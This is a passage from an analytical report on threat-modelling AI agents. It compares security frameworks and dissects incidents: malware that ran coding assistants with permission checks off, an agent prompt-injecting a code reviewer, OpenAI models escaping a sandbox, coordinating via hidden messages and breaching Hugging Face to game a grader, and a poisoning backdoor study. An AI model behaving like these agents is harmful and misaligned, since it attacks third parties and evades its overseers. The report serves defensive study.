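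Scoring methods designed for AI systems have much the same problem. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood from 1, for attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, to 5, for attacks that need little expertise because automated tools exist. Their scale has no rating for an assistant acting on its own initiative. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, build attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant and score each leaf with a standard formula for software flaws. The formula multiplies four factors: how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. If the purchasing assistant acted on its own initiative, the formula would measure how easily the assistant could send the file, which is very easy because sending email is part of its job, but not how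 likely the assistant is to try.

Safety engineers have a better tool for events that nobody intends, the attack-fault tree, which combines deliberate attacks with accidental failures. In an example from *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024), a bank robber needs the alarm off and the vault open. The robber can hack the alarm, but a power cut might also disable it, and staff might leave the vault open by accident. Analysts assign probabilities to failures and costs to attack steps, so they don't have to measure both in the same way. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) applies the method to a drone that might hit someone because a rotor is damaged, or because an attacker floods its communications and makes it lose control of its path.

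In such a tree, the manufacturer could enter the assistant acting on its own initiative as a failure with a probability of 0.01. That works well for an assistant that breaks a rule by accident. It works less well for one that notices its surroundings, because that assistant could wait until the guard has gone home, whereas the timing of an ordinary failure, such as a power cut, doesn't depend on whether the guard is there.

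Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg shows how much an attacker gains by waiting to see which components fail. In the example, a system has two components and shuts down if either is lost. Each component has a 0.5 probability of failing by chance, and is lost only if it fails and an attacker also spends 10 on attacking it. An attacker who has to choose in advance can spend 10 for a 0.5 chance of success or 20 for a 0.75 chance. An attacker who waits can attack one failed component, or do nothing if both are working, and so has a 0.75 chance of success without ever spending more than 10.

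Suppose the manufacturer's outgoing check works perfectly except on the one day in ten when it is switched off for updates. An injected email arrives on an arbitrary day, so the check misses it with probability 0.1. An assistant that could see when the check was off, and waited, would get past it every time. The risk of the assistant sending the file on its own initiative would rise from 0.001 to 0.01, although neither the check nor the assistant's inclination to send the file had changed. To represent this, the team would need a leaf that occurs by chance, like a failure, and then chooses its moment, like an attacker, but an attack-fault tree models failures and attacks as separate leaves.

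The evidence that today's assistants oppose people this deliberately is weak, so it is reasonable to start with a plain failure and treat the watchful assistant as a harsher case. But an assistant can be persistent without meaning to oppose anyone. If it is just eager to close queries, it may respond to a blocked message by trying again with a smaller attachment. If each try had an independent 0.1 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five tries would succeed is 0.41, and the tree's single chance a year would be far too optimistic.

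### Trees for agents in 2026

Attack trees published for AI agents this year mostly describe attacks on the agent. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) comes closest to addressing an agent that changes sides. Schneider, a security consultant, recommends treating every agent as a potential adversary with "two faces", one that goes rogue and one that an attacker hijacks, and writes that teams forget the hijacked one. The worked example gives a tree only for the hijacked agent, not for the rogue one. The attack in that tree requires four conditions: a developer installs a malicious tool, hidden instructions reach the developer's agent, the tool has access to stored credentials, and the agent can contact outside addresses.

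The method for choosing a root may be part of the reason. Schneider has teams write a short story in which a named character wants to do something so that a particular harm occurs, and regards a story without such a character as "usually not a threat, just a worry". The purchasing assistant can be the character, and its goal can be to close every payment query, but leaking the supplier file is a side effect of pursuing that goal. The format works for rogue agents if the team replaces "so that" with "with the result that".

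Nagaraja and Bahsi include a malicious user as well as injected instructions, so they partly cover the assistant's role as a tool. But like their STRIDE analysis, their attack trees leave out the assistant's role as a possible adversary, because the root of each tree is an attacker's objective.

Van hamme and colleagues include a branch with no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". Customers who have paid lose their bookings, and the system tries to refund them. For such events, the method replaces the attacker's skill with an estimate of how likely the event is, so it doesn't need a price for the attack. They use the branch only for hallucination, which this report counts as error. They leave out a malicious user, which is understandable because the only user is the developer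 who owns the business.

Adding the agent's own initiative to their tree would take one more leaf, which could use the same kind of estimate. The permitted list of recipients would work as before, because it is a fixed rule, but a check that relied on the agent's own model would need a new rating. Schneider advises giving every high-priority node at least two independent controls, which raises the same issue. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of attempts together miss 1%. But two copies of one model that each miss 90% of own-initiative attempts could together still miss 90%, because they may always fail on the same messages.

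## Do frameworks written for AI agents handle the three roles better?

STRIDE and attack trees both date from the 1990s, long before language models had access to email. Since 2025, several organisations have published frameworks for AI agents, which might handle the three roles better. The four explanations for the lost supplier file provide a simple test. A framework passes if it covers the white text, the employee with a buyer and the matching service, and if a team using it would distinguish these from one another and from an honest mix-up like the Harlow one.

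### Sorting by place, failure or culprit

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) presented MAESTRO, the framework that Bishop Fox used alongside STRIDE. It sorts threats by the layer of the system in which they arise. The seven layers are the foundation model, the data operations that feed it, the agent framework, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users, applications and other agents. A team goes through the layers one at a time and then looks for threats that span more than one.

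OWASP's guide to agentic AI mostly sorts threats by what goes wrong. Version 1.1, from December 2025, lists 17 threats (T1 to T17), such as memory poisoning and resource overload. In the same month, OWASP (2025) published the shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (ASI01 to ASI10), developed with more than 100 specialists.

ATLAS, a framework from the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks by what the attacker does. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques against systems that use AI. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as a first foothold, and a technique is a way to get it. The November 2025 version had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

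Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks mainly by who intends harm, which gives them misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Their fourth area, structural risks, covers harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. Suppose the purchasing assistants of two hundred manufacturers all read the same rumour of a steel shortage and order early. Their combined orders cause the shortage, although each assistant did what its company wanted. The three roles don't cover that case either, because they describe one assistant at a time.

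| Framework | Sorts by | Victim role | Tool role | Adversary role | Roles kept distinct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | Yes, in every layer | Only users who break through a safeguard | Named, but illustrated with corrupted or poisoned agents | No |
| OWASP T1 to T17 | What goes wrong | Yes, in most entries | Only users who break through a safeguard | T7 | Partly, because T7 has two definitions |
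| OWASP Top 10 | What goes wrong | Yes, chiefly ASI01 and ASI06 | No entry of its own | ASI10, together with compromised agents | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | Yes | Only attacks on the AI system itself | Outside its scope | Covers attackers only |
| NIST's request of January 2026 | Source of the risk | Yes | Not among the examples | Yes | Yes, for the two roles it includes |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Layer where a control applies | Yes | Largely outside its scope | Yes, under "misaligned agent actions" | No |
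| Google DeepMind's four areas | Who means harm | No | Misuse | Misalignment | Yes |

### Invoice fraud in three places

Frameworks written for AI agents handle the victim role best. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker hides instructions in something a company's assistant reads. The assistant then replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the payment.

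OWASP files this under T15, human manipulation, because the last step depends on a person's trust. It would also fit T6, in which an attacker redirects the agent's goals. If the false account number had been stored in the assistant's notes, it would fit T1, memory poisoning, as well. The overlap does little harm here because a team that starts from any of the three entries will identify the attacker as an outsider who deceives the assistant.

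ATLAS is strong in the same area. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* rates ATLAS's coverage highest for prompt injection, attacks on the documents a model retrieves, tampering with training and supply chains, and abuse of trust between agents. A release in spring 2025 added 19 techniques, including planting false entries among retrieved documents. ATLAS doesn't cover the matching service, but it is only meant to catalogue adversaries' techniques.

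OWASP's list has a broader purpose, yet 14 of the 17 definitions in its main table describe attacks. The exceptions are T7 (misaligned behaviour), T8 (actions that nobody can trace because of poor logging) and T13 (malicious or compromised agents in a multi-agent system).

### Misusing a tool and being one

OWASP's entry for "tool misuse", T2, covers attackers who trick an agent into abusing its tools, such as a mail program, while it stays within its permissions. It doesn't cover the employee with a buyer, who misuses the assistant itself. A manufacturer's analyst who is worried about that employee might tick off T2 because of its name and wrongly believe that dishonest staff are covered.

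The Top 10 has an entry with almost the same name, ASI02, but a different definition. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board, quotes it as covering an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but applies a legitimate tool "in an unsafe or unintended way". That definition doesn't require an attacker. All four versions of the leak fit it, because each time the assistant used file access and email that the company had given it, so ASI02 covers the dishonest employee's case but doesn't distinguish it from the others.

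When the frameworks cover a dishonest user, it is usually one who gets past a restriction. Huang lists jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safety filters. OWASP describes an attacker who tells a chatbot to ignore its original instructions, and a confused deputy with higher privileges than the user it serves. The Frontier Model Forum describes direct prompt injection as a user overriding the system's instructions and guardrails. The employee with a buyer may be fully entitled to see the supplier file, and asks for it in a polite sentence about a year-end reconciliation, without overriding any instructions or gaining any privileges.

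The Forum also defines its subject in a way that leaves out much of the tool role. Its June 2026 brief limits agent security to settings where agents are "benignly deployed" and treats the use of agents for offensive cyberattacks as a separate problem, which excludes the spies who ran Claude Code. This division is reasonable, since a company securing its own agent can do little about somebody else's. But the employee's case is hard to place, because the manufacturer deployed the assistant benignly, only the user is malicious, and exporting a file is hardly a cyberattack.

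Shah and colleagues have the least trouble with this case, because misuse is one of their four areas and doesn't require a broken safeguard. They have more trouble with the white text, because none of the four areas is specifically for it.

### Misalignment with somebody behind it

Huang reviewed six older threat modelling methods, including STRIDE, and named goal misalignment among the things they miss. Goal misalignment means that an agent's goals drift from their intended purpose. This sounds like the adversary role, but Huang's example is a "corrupted" stock-trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains. Huang lists goal misalignment again among the threats that cross layers, this time with data poisoning as the example cause.

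The foundation model layer shows the gap most clearly. Huang lists six threats there, all of them attacks: inputs crafted to fool the model, theft of the model, backdoors, attempts to find out what was in the training data, poisoning of that data, and repurposing the model for a malicious task. A habit of closing queries by any means, learned from an honest developer's badly chosen reward, would also arise in this layer, but it is not listed. A different layer of MAESTRO does include a threat with this kind of cause, security agents that break regulations because of improper training. A team could extend that idea to other agents, but would have to think of doing so.

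OWASP's T7, "misaligned and deceptive behaviours", comes closer. In the main table, it arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input", which is almost a definition of the adversary role. A few pages later, in a section that guides readers through the threats, OWASP instead defines T7 as occurring when attackers exploit prompt injection or the AI's tendency to bypass constraints in pursuit of its goals.

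The five scenarios listed under the second definition fit the first one better, because none of them mentions an attacker. They include a trading agent that breaks rules to meet its profit targets, an agent that changes its own availability settings to avoid being shut down, and one that pretends to have impaired vision so that a person will solve a CAPTCHA for it.

Someone investigating the matching service under the first definition would ask what the assistant had learned to pursue. An investigator using the second would search the morning's mail for hidden text, find none, and perhaps conclude that the attacker had removed the evidence.

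The remedies for T7 are mixed up in a similar way. OWASP's first recommendation, training models to recognise and refuse harmful tasks, is a defence against the employee with a buyer. But the assistant that used the matching service was given a harmless task, settling payment queries. The other recommendations, such as human confirmation of high-risk actions, are more relevant to that case.

The place of honest error is equally unclear. OWASP's introduction describes cascading hallucinations, in which one agent gets something wrong and other agents build on it, as possible without an attacker. But the main table calls this threat "cascading hallucination attacks" (T5), and T7 excludes random error. Neither T5 nor T7 clearly covers the Harlow mix-up, a single misread sentence that no attacker prompted.

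### One entry for rogues

The last entry in the Top 10 is ASI10, Rogue Agents, which sources describe differently. Resilient Cyber quotes a definition that begins with "malicious or compromised AI agents". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" through repeated injections, drift in its behaviour or compromised components. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, but its entry for ASI10 doesn't mention compromise.

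On the broadest reading, one entry covers both an assistant that an outsider has taken over and one that learned a bad habit in training. The same slides use "persistent misalignment" for the result of ASI06, in which an attacker poisons an agent's memory. Used this way, "misalignment" no longer distinguishes the adversary role from the victim role. The Frontier Model Forum's term "misaligned agent actions" is broader still and includes ordinary errors.

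OWASP classifies the same incident differently in its threat list and its Top 10, although it synchronised the two documents and released them together. In the incident, a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database. The threat list puts it under supply chain attacks, which OWASP defines as adversaries compromising upstream components, while the Top 10 puts it under rogue agents.

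NIST's January 2026 request for information is tidier, because it lists harm without adversarial input separately from attacks. But it only asks for comments, so it offers no method for finding either. NIST's general AI risk management framework doesn't fill that gap. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) are too high-level to list operational threats. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the agency's more recent playbook on rogue agents leaves victims dangerously exposed.

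### Is the cause any of the defender's business?

A practitioner could reply that these distinctions matter more to philosophers than to someone securing a purchasing assistant on a deadline, who needs a list of what can go wrong and what to do about each problem. Nobody knows in advance whether the next leak will start with a supplier's email or with the model's training, and the file is exposed in both cases.

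PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, describes ASI10 as covering how an agent behaves once it has begun to diverge, whatever the cause. In one of the summary's scenarios, an agent keeps leaking data after the defenders have removed the poisoned source. This focus on behaviour is useful because a team that closed the case after finding the original email would miss the continuing leak.

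Many of the recommended controls also apply whatever the cause of an agent's behaviour. For ASI02, Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP advises approval for individual actions, isolated environments for running code and limits on outgoing data. A limit on outgoing data could stop the supplier file from leaving in all four stories. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) turns each of the ten entries into controls, signs to watch for and governance checks. It pairs them with guidance that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued in May 2026. Those agencies advise organisations to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature, which organisations can do without knowing why an agent might behave that way.

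OWASP's separate list for language model applications has moved in the same direction. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition, as Constantin reports in *The hardest AI security problems* (2026). An application has excessive agency when it can do more than its job requires. The manufacturer can correct that without deciding whom to suspect.

The lists are less practical than this defence implies. *MCP-38*, a rival catalogue for a common standard that connects agents to tools, gives the example of a tool that changes its behaviour after someone has approved it. This threat partly fits several of OWASP's agent categories but matches none precisely, which makes it harder for an engineer to act on. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both OWASP lists with giving teams accessible, testable categories, but finds them difficult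 to turn into controls. Both critics have their own frameworks to promote, but the overlap they criticise is clear in the invoice fraud.

Testing raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer tests for ASI10 by sending its assistant a few hundred emails with hidden instructions. If the assistant resists them all, the team may mark the entry as done. But PointGuard AI's scenarios for the same entry include an agent that is told to minimise costs and deletes the company's backups because that saves the most money. Hostile emails would not reveal this tendency. To find it, the team would have to give the assistant a backlog of legitimate payment queries, a rule that makes the backlog slow to clear, and a tempting way round the rule.

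The repair also depends on the cause of the failure. The company can delete a false note that an outsider planted in the assistant's memory, but if the assistant learned the behaviour in training, the company has to restrict the assistant, replace the model or ask the developer to retrain it. A team also needs to know what could cause a failure to estimate how often it will happen, because counting fraudulent suppliers doesn't help predict failures that come from the model's training.

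The practitioner's defence therefore holds for controls that limit what the assistant can do, but not for tests, repairs and estimates. This is a reason to add to the lists rather than replace them. Next to each entry, the team can write what might cause it: an outsider, the user, the model's training or a plain mistake. For ASI10, the manufacturer would then have at least two lines instead of one, and the test with hidden instructions would cover only the first.

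## Can one incident put the assistant in several roles?

Each leak in the purchasing assistant's four stories had a single cause, but several incidents in 2025 and 2026 had more than one. A team that writes a cause next to each entry in its list will sometimes need to write several.

### An impostor in the user's seat

Programmers download Nx, a tool for building software, about four million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers began publishing tampered versions of it on npm, the public repository for JavaScript packages. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) traces the attack to a flawed automation script in Nx's code repository. The script ran any commands in the title of a proposed code change. The attackers used this flaw to steal the publishing token for Nx, which works like a password.

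Any developer who installed a tampered version also ran a hidden program, which stole credentials for GitHub and npm. The program then looked for an AI assistant on the machine (Claude Code, Google's Gemini or Amazon's Q). If it found one, it started the assistant with permission checks switched off and told it to search the disk and list files that might be worth stealing, such as cryptocurrency wallets and keys. The program uploaded what it collected to a public page under the developer's own GitHub account.

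The assistant was a victim, because outside attackers had turned it against the developer it served. It was also in much the same position as an assistant with a malicious user, because the attackers' program typed the request where the developer's own requests go, rather than hiding an instruction in something the assistant was reading. As with pasted text, distrusting only emails and web pages would not have helped.

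Refusal, normally a safeguard against misuse, did help. GitGuardian (2025), a security firm that examined the stolen data, found that the program had targeted assistants on 366 systems, and that only 95 produced the requested list. Some assistants replied that the request looked like credential theft. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Many of the 271 failures had causes other than refusal, such as an account without credit or a search that covered only Nx's own folder.

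The attackers used at least three different prompts in about two hours. One told the assistant that it was carrying out an authorised penetration test, a lie similar to the one the spies told Claude Code. This time, Wiz found that mentioning penetration testing led to refusals.

The assistants contributed little to the damage. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken with the assistants' help, while the whole incident leaked more than 2,000. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, which did not require an assistant.

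An AI error may also have started the incident. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) estimates that Claude Code generated the flawed automation script, but offers no evidence. If the estimate is right, an honest request to Claude Code led to the flaw that attackers later used to reach other people's copies of it.

### One assistant attacks another

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began scanning public repositories for automation scripts with weaknesses like the one in Nx. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) lists seven targets, including projects belonging to Microsoft and Datadog. Sharma says in one place that the bot ran its own code in four of them, and in another that it did so in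 six.

If the profile was accurate, the bot was probably a tool, since somebody presumably set it up to break into systems. It is less clear how much of the campaign that person intended, because the bot seems to have chosen its own targets.

One of the targets used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The reviewer first read a file of project instructions, which the project's set-up treated as trusted. The bot proposed a change that replaced this file with instructions to alter the project's front page and post a comment approving the change. So one assistant, probably acting as a tool, was trying to make another assistant a victim, and by the bot's own description both ran on Claude models.

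The reviewer recognised the attack and refused, and did the same when the bot tried a subtler version. Two refusals are weak evidence that it would always refuse. But Sharma points out that the project had also limited the reviewer's tools to reading and commenting, so it couldn't have made the changes even if the bot had fooled it.

### Who reached the agents' software?

In the most alarming account of the hackerbot-claw story, the bot went on to compromise LiteLLM, which many AI agents depend on. Agent frameworks use it to connect to language models. Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on 24 March 2026. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that these were available for about 40 minutes. Help Net Security reports three hours and nearly 47,000 downloads in *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

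LiteLLM's developers believe that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in their release process, according to a statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had been dealing with an intrusion for weeks. Its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that attackers stole a privileged token in late February. The company replaced its credentials but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used the access they still had to publish malicious versions of Trivy.

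Two accounts that blame the bot hackerbot-claw are probably wrong about who was responsible. Help Net Security, reporting on an OWASP review, says the bot stole LiteLLM's publishing token and needed no human direction after launch. Sharma blames it for the February theft from Trivy. On the website *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy labels as false the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. He attributes the February theft to a different account and the March attacks to the criminal group TeamPCP. Aqua Security considers the link to TeamPCP plausible, partly because the malware contained the group's name, but notes that this could be a false flag.

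The bot may still have been involved. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* reports that the day after the theft, someone used the stolen credentials to create branches in Trivy's repository with the same emoji name that hackerbot-claw used in its proposals.

The attribution affects what the incident is evidence for. If the bot carried out the whole attack, one AI assistant compromised the software behind many others with almost no human help. If TeamPCP did it, people attacked the software that agents rely on, as criminals have long attacked other software, and the incident is little evidence about autonomous attackers.

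The February intrusion into Trivy also led to a repeat of the Nx technique. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a tampered Trivy extension for a popular code editor. The extension contained code designed to make the developer's own AI assistant collect sensitive information and send it out.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any outside attacker. The models were supposed to attack only practice targets, as in Anthropic's four test incidents.

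OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which its models had never solved. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. Some of them found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, and they left one another messages in its folder names. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

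The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. According to OpenAI's technical report, over the next three days agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers.

OpenAI considers cheating on the tests a primary cause. During one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to find hidden files or grading code became more common, and training reinforced them. On the agents' message board, 93% of the exercises discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Many agents already had the right answer but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, but the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy it.

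This fits the adversary role, because no user or attacker had asked for the break-in. The same models may not behave this way when customers use them, because OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the tests. It later found that the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The agents also influenced one another. One was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it paused, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. This resembled a prompt injection, in that the agent followed an instruction from a party with no right to give one, but here that party was another agent pursuing its own task.

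Other agents read the board and left, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The incident therefore involved agents that attacked on their own initiative, at least one that acted on another's false authorisation, and some that refused to take part.

Hugging Face saw the incident as an attack from outside. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried out the attack.

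### Corrupted before delivery

An attacker can also change a model before its customers receive it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the data that a developer will use for training. Publishing a web page may be enough, because developers train on enormous amounts of public web text. One possible result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

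*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to poison a model. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with proportionately more text for the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

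Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in their input. To check whether this worked, they compared how random the models' output was with and without the trigger.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no clear protection. Its 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

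Gibberish is a nuisance that somebody would soon notice. The study did not show that 250 web pages could teach a model something as specific as leaking a supplier file. The researchers also created a more harmful backdoor, which made models comply with dangerous requests, but they did this by fine-tuning existing models on poisoned examples. The study left open whether the number of pages needed stays constant for much larger commercial models, and whether a backdoor planted this way would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A real attacker would also have to get the pages into the developer's training data, whereas the researchers put them there themselves.

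Suppose somebody nevertheless managed to plant a backdoor in the purchasing assistant's model that made it send out the supplier file whenever it read the phrase "under our standing framework terms". The model would have been a victim during training, but in use it would behave like an adversary, because an ordinary business phrase would trigger the leak and a filter looking for hidden instructions would find none. An attacker did request the leak, but perhaps two years earlier and on a web page that no longer exists. As with other unwanted behaviour learned in training, the manufacturer couldn't remove the backdoor on its own.

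### When the suspect is the vendor

The developer has far more control over a model than someone who plants web pages does. In 2026, that control became the subject of a legal dispute between the US government and Anthropic. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

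The argument against the designation is that it punished Anthropic for its views. In August, a federal court in California agreed about a parallel designation under a different law, which it ruled was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about influence. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

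The premise of the government's argument is sound as threat modelling. A customer that can't inspect how a model was trained depends on the developer's good faith, and a model that secretly served its developer would be the developer's tool inside the customer's organisation. But this is true of every developer, so showing that one vendor is riskier than another would take evidence about the particular vendor's motives, or about how easily it could change a model already in use.

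The manufacturer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It could insist on a fixed version of the model so that the developer can't change the assistant's behaviour without notice. That wouldn't remove unwanted behaviour already in the model, such as a tendency to close queries by any means, and it would delay repairs, because the developer would correct such behaviour through the same kind of update.

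### Roles for steps

Suppose white text hidden in an email instructs the purchasing assistant to send the supplier file to someone posing as an auditor. The assistant tries, but the company's check on outgoing email blocks the attachment because it contains too many records. The email doesn't mention the check, but the assistant has learned to finish tasks, so it splits the file into batches small enough to pass. An employee who has been looking for a way to sell the suppliers' bank details notices the batches in the sent mail and asks the assistant to forward copies to a private address.

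| Step | Source of the harm | Role | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tries to send the file to the false auditor | An outsider | Victim | Stopping text in suppliers' mail from starting an export |
| It splits the file to get past the check | A habit from training | Adversary | Training it to stop and report when a check blocks it |
| It forwards copies to the private address | The user | Tool | A second person's approval |

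If the company recorded all this as a prompt injection, it would probably improve its email filter and leave the other two problems unfixed. The assistant might then split the next large attachment that the check blocked, even if the request came from an honest employee.

It is therefore more accurate to assign roles to the steps of an incident than to the assistant. In the Nx and Hugging Face incidents, assistants given much the same harmful request sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so a single label for the assistant would be wrong in many of those runs. Even one step can need two labels, as when the Nx malware took the user's place.

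The objection is that a habit from training lasts beyond any single step, and every copy of the model probably shares it. So the manufacturer should also record the habit under that version of the model, and look for the same behaviour wherever it uses that version.

Dividing an incident into steps also takes judgement. A workable rule is to start a new step whenever a different party starts giving the instructions or the assistant does something harmful that its instructions didn't call for. Under that rule, the agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems began a new step when it obeyed the "GO".

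## After an incident, how can a team tell which role the assistant played?

In the invented case of the manufacturer, investigators would start with one line in a mail log, showing that the purchasing assistant sent the supplier file to an outside address. The credentials were valid, and the assistant had permission to read the file and to send mail. The line would look the same whether the instruction came from hidden white text in an email or from an employee who had a buyer for the file, or whether the assistant acted without any instruction, because the harness runs every tool request with the same company credentials.

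### Before anyone knows the cause

The company has to stop further losses without destroying the evidence. Killing the assistant's process would stop it but also erase the input it was working from, which may be the only full copy of what the model read. AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a June 2026 playbook from an open project for incident investigators, therefore recommends revoking the agent's access at the services it uses, then suspending the process with its memory intact. The playbook draws on public cases, but its maintainer says it has not yet been proven in real incidents. The playbook also warns against relying on a typed order to stop. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails despite repeated stop commands until its operator killed the process.

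The manufacturer would cancel the assistant's access to the mailbox, the supplier file and the scripting tool, and look for scheduled jobs that might still run. It should also warn its suppliers, because a thief could use their bank details while the investigation continues. If staff can open the supplier file themselves, the manufacturer might block all bulk exports for a few days, which would hinder a dishonest employee without accusing anyone.

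Then the team copies the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence from AI systems by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory go first, followed by the full input assembled for the model, which usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it. Model weights and training data last longest. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so the manufacturer should ask the assistant's developer on the first day to preserve its records.

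### Tracing the request

Investigators first need to confirm that the file left. *AgentTriage* (2026), a study of security diagnosis for agents, points out that a model's closing message can't show whether an action was completed or only proposed. Investigators can tell by checking for a tool request and a tool result with the same identifier.

The most useful record is the full input that the model received before it sent the file, with the origin of each part. If the white text is in that input, an outsider becomes the leading suspect. The origin labels have to come from the harness, because an attacker can write anything in an email. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents against injection, includes a test attack that begins as an important message from the user and ends with the user's name.

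*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records whether each value in a tool request came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one. In the supplier file case, the value to check is the recipient's address. The false auditor's address came from a supplier's email, and the private address came from an employee's request. The matching service's address probably came from a web page, which is also an untrusted source, but nothing on the page asked for the file. The record shows where the assistant found the address, but not why it decided to send the file there.

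A user's request for an export suggests the tool role, but an honest employee might make the same request for a year-end reconciliation. The team has to check facts outside the system, such as whether a reconciliation was due and who owns the private address. Some apparent user requests don't come from people. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the files that OpenClaw leaves on a computer and found that when it hands part of a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as a user's message. An investigator who read only that transcript could blame an employee for something the assistant wrote.

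If the assistant keeps notes, the team needs a copy as they stood at the time of the leak, with the date and source of each entry. A false note about a supplier's bank points to an outsider even when that day's mail contains nothing suspicious. But an assistant that can edit its own records can spoil the evidence, so records made by other software are more reliable. For example, the assistant logged its message to the matching service as a routine enquiry, but the mail server would have recorded an attachment.

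Investigators need to know the exact model version because a developer may update a model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the version and settings that produced it. Without this link, an investigator may test a different model from the one that caused the harm.

They also point out that the party first affected often can't get the evidence that would best explain the cause. The manufacturer can find white text in its own logs, but to establish that training produced a habit of closing queries regardless of the consequences, it would probably need the developer, who holds the weights and the training records.

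### The assistant's own explanation

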